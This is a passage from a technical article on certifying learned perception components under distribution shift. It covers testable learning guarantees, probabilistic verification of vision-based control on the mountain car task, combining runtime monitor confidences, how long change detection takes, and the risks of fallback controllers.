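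The main bet still needs correct answers, because the scores depend on them. It also requires that the next example depend on past examples only as a collection, not on their order, a condition that the first four versions of the paper left out. Prinster and colleagues now give a three-observation counterexample that shows why some such restriction is necessary. Their experiments meet the condition, but the frames from a moving car do not, because each depends mainly on the one before it.

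### Accepting only with a guarantee

The tests so far limit false alarms, so their silence proves little. A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms at all. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, reverse the burden of proof. Their algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier, under two requirements:

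- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on Q.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs have the same distribution under Q as under P, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Soundness holds for every Q, as long as some classifier in the chosen class is always right under both distributions. Without the completeness requirement, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by rejecting every input.

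If no classifier in the class is perfect, the guarantee weakens to a constant times λ, plus ε. As in the discrepancy bounds of the second section, λ is the smallest sum of error rates on P and Q that any classifier in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that a term proportional to λ is unavoidable. Suppose Q contains the same images as P, but the correct answers differ on 2% of them because a new rule counts parked bicycles as obstacles. The algorithm has to accept because the images are the same, and its classifier can be wrong on that 2%. Guaranteeing an error rate of 0.1% therefore requires *assuming* that λ is below 0.1%.

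The number of samples needed to compare P and Q in full grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. One of the algorithms instead compares only the averages of products of a few coordinates. This is enough if the correct labelling lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close to each other on average under P. The polynomials enclose the labelling at every point, so they still enclose it under Q, and the matching averages keep them close there. Even this takes a lot of computation for images, since 1,000 coordinates and products of up to four factors give about 42 billion averages.

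Klivans and colleagues found algorithms for half-spaces (classifiers that separate two classes by a flat surface), intersections of half-spaces, decision trees and small logical formulas. They assumed P is a simple distribution, such as a normal one. For some other classes, including convex sets, they proved that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. In 2024, Chandrasekaran and colleagues separated training from testing, so that a user with little computing power can check a classifier that someone else trained. Some of their tests also accept many harmless shifts, not only an unchanged distribution.

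*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) covers neural networks that output numbers. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, the running time is polynomial if the inputs under P are bounded and rare extreme values do not dominate their averages. The paper also covers deeper networks and other smooth or piecewise linear neurons, but the running time is often very long. For one hidden layer of ten neurons with arbitrary activation functions of bounded slope and ε = 0.1, the running time formula contains a factor of about 2^630, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

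The guarantee for these networks limits the root-mean-square error. A team would need a root-mean-square error of about 3 centimetres to conclude that at most 0.1% of distance estimates are off by more than a metre. Acceptance covers only the distribution that the unlabelled inputs came from. If the agent behaves differently next week, the team has to run the test again.

### Checking whether a new environment fits a verified model

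A team can also ask whether a guarantee for the whole system carries over. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, do this before deployment, using data from the new environment. One of their examples is mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car is too weak to climb a hill directly and has to gain speed by first backing up the opposite slope. A network estimates the car's position from noisy images. The method has four steps:

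1. Divide the car's positions and speeds into 1,008 cells. In each cell, collect 100 images and count how often the network's error falls into each of several ranges.
2. Replace each frequency by a Clopper–Pearson interval. Then work out which cells the car can reach next for each estimate. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a Markov model with a range in place of each probability.
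3. Use a model checker to find the probabilities within these ranges that are worst for the car. This gives a lower bound on the chance of success.
4. Collect estimates in the new environment. For each cell, start by treating all error distributions as equally plausible, update with Bayes' rule, and compute the probability that the true distribution lies within the intervals.

Suppose the interval for a wrong estimate in some cell runs from 2% to 12%. If 5 of 100 new images give a wrong estimate, the probability that the environment matches the model is 97%. With 15 wrong estimates, it is about 15%. With none, it is 13%, although the network has become more reliable, because the last step tests for a match with the model, which is a stricter condition than safety.

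For mountain car, the model checker gave a success probability of at least 99.91% within 200 steps from each of two easy starting states. In one, the car is already on the final slope at top speed, and at that speed would reach the goal in about four steps. The bound therefore gives no assurance about the hard part of the task, building up speed in the valley. The new data came from 50 runs with the same image noise as before, so this experiment did not test a distribution shift.

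Peper and colleagues tested shifts on a simpler simulated system, in which an agent moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate. In four unshifted environments, the reported probability that the model fit the environment was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a large bias in the estimates, it was 0%, and the agent's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. They left out smaller shifts because they could not determine whether those environments still matched the model.

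The reported probabilities are medians over all cells, but the guarantee requires every cell to fit. If each of the 576 cells in the simpler system independently had a 78% chance of fitting, the chance that all of them fit would be about 10^-62. The median therefore can't serve as a certificate's confidence level, though it may be a useful warning signal.

### Combining several monitors

A proof about a whole system usually rests on several assumptions, which different monitors may check. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate at runtime the probability that all the assumptions hold. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a probability, and use recorded data to adjust the outputs so that an assumption holds about 80% of the time when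 its monitor outputs 80%. Finally, they combine the outputs, for example by multiplying them, so that 90% and 80% give 72%.

Multiplying the monitors' outputs treats the assumptions as independent. The union bound doesn't require independence, and at high confidence it gives nearly the same result, as with the contracts in the previous section. Errors in the outputs matter more than the choice between these two methods. Under some independence conditions, Ruchkin and colleagues bound the average error of the product of two monitors' outputs. If each output is off by at most 5 percentage points and has a standard deviation of 20 points, the bound is about 14 points.

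The method was tested on another version of mountain car, in which the hill was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed, and on a simulated underwater vehicle with a fin that sometimes got stuck. Each monitor was scored by how often it gave a moment from a safe run higher confidence than a moment from an unsafe run. For the car, the product did so 78% of the time, compared with 70% and 67% for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the figures were 82%, 80% and 66%. The product's confidence differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes by an average of 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle. An operator could use such a signal to decide when to slow down, but it is too inaccurate to confirm a failure rate of 0.1%.

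### How many failures come before the alarm

Suppose a component makes no errors until a shift moves 0.1% of its inputs into a region where it always fails. If each run calls the component once, the chance of at least one such input in n runs is 1 − 0.999^n, which reaches 95% after about 3,000 runs. The first such input already causes a failure, and the monitor can count it only if someone finds out that the answer was wrong.

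A single failure is enough evidence of a change only if the component never failed before. For a component certified at a 0.1% failure rate, three failures in 3,000 runs are normal. Suppose the rate rises to 0.2%. A test that counts failures and has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm then needs at least 11,900 labelled inputs on average to detect the change, including about 24 failures. If the rate rises to 1%, the minimum is about 330 inputs, including about three failures. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that its method's expected delay shrinks as a shift becomes more harmful.

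A fleet can spread the delay over many vehicles. If 1,000 cars pool their results, a delay of 11,900 inputs is about 12 inputs per car. Pooling doesn't reduce the total number of failures, and it requires all the cars to experience the same shift.

A check on a single input can act sooner because it doesn't have to wait for failures. If a program detects snow before it calls the classifier, it can handle even the first snowy frame in another way. A check that catches nine out of ten failing inputs reduces failures from 0.1% to 0.01% of frames. But someone has to anticipate snow, and the check itself needs a certificate.

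### Falling back after an alarm

Ruchkin and colleagues mention several responses to an alarm, such as switching to a backup controller, carrying out a recovery manoeuvre or asking a person for help. Such a fallback can prevent later failures if it works without the suspect component and there is still time to act. It must also be safe in the situation where the alarm occurs. A car on an empty road can stop using its radar, but the same stop in dense traffic may cause a crash. False alarms carry this risk too. If they trigger emergency stops in 1% of runs and 0.5% of those stops end in a collision, they cause collisions in 0.005% of runs.

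The fallback also changes the component's next inputs. If motion blur causes the alarm, slowing down sharpens the images. The car can then enter the loop described in the sixth section, where good results at low speed permit a return to high speed. To find out whether normal speed is safe again, the team needs images taken at that speed, which a human driver can collect while the classifier runs without controlling the car.

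The limit on false alarms covers the time up to the first alarm. The team then has to start a new test, and each restart can add another 1% to the chance of a false alarm. The alarm also filters the component's inputs, so the remaining ones follow a different distribution. If a fallback takes over on 20% of frames, up to 0.1%/0.8 = 0.125% of the remaining calls can fail.

The program selects the backup's inputs much more narrowly. Suppose the backup is a second learned component, certified to fail on at most 0.1% of ordinary frames, and the program calls it only after an alarm, on 1% of frames. Up to 10% of its calls can then fail. To certify it at 0.1% on the frames it actually receives, the team would need 4,603 independent tests without a failure on frames that follow an alarm. Because only one frame in a hundred follows an alarm, the team would have to record about 460,000 frames.
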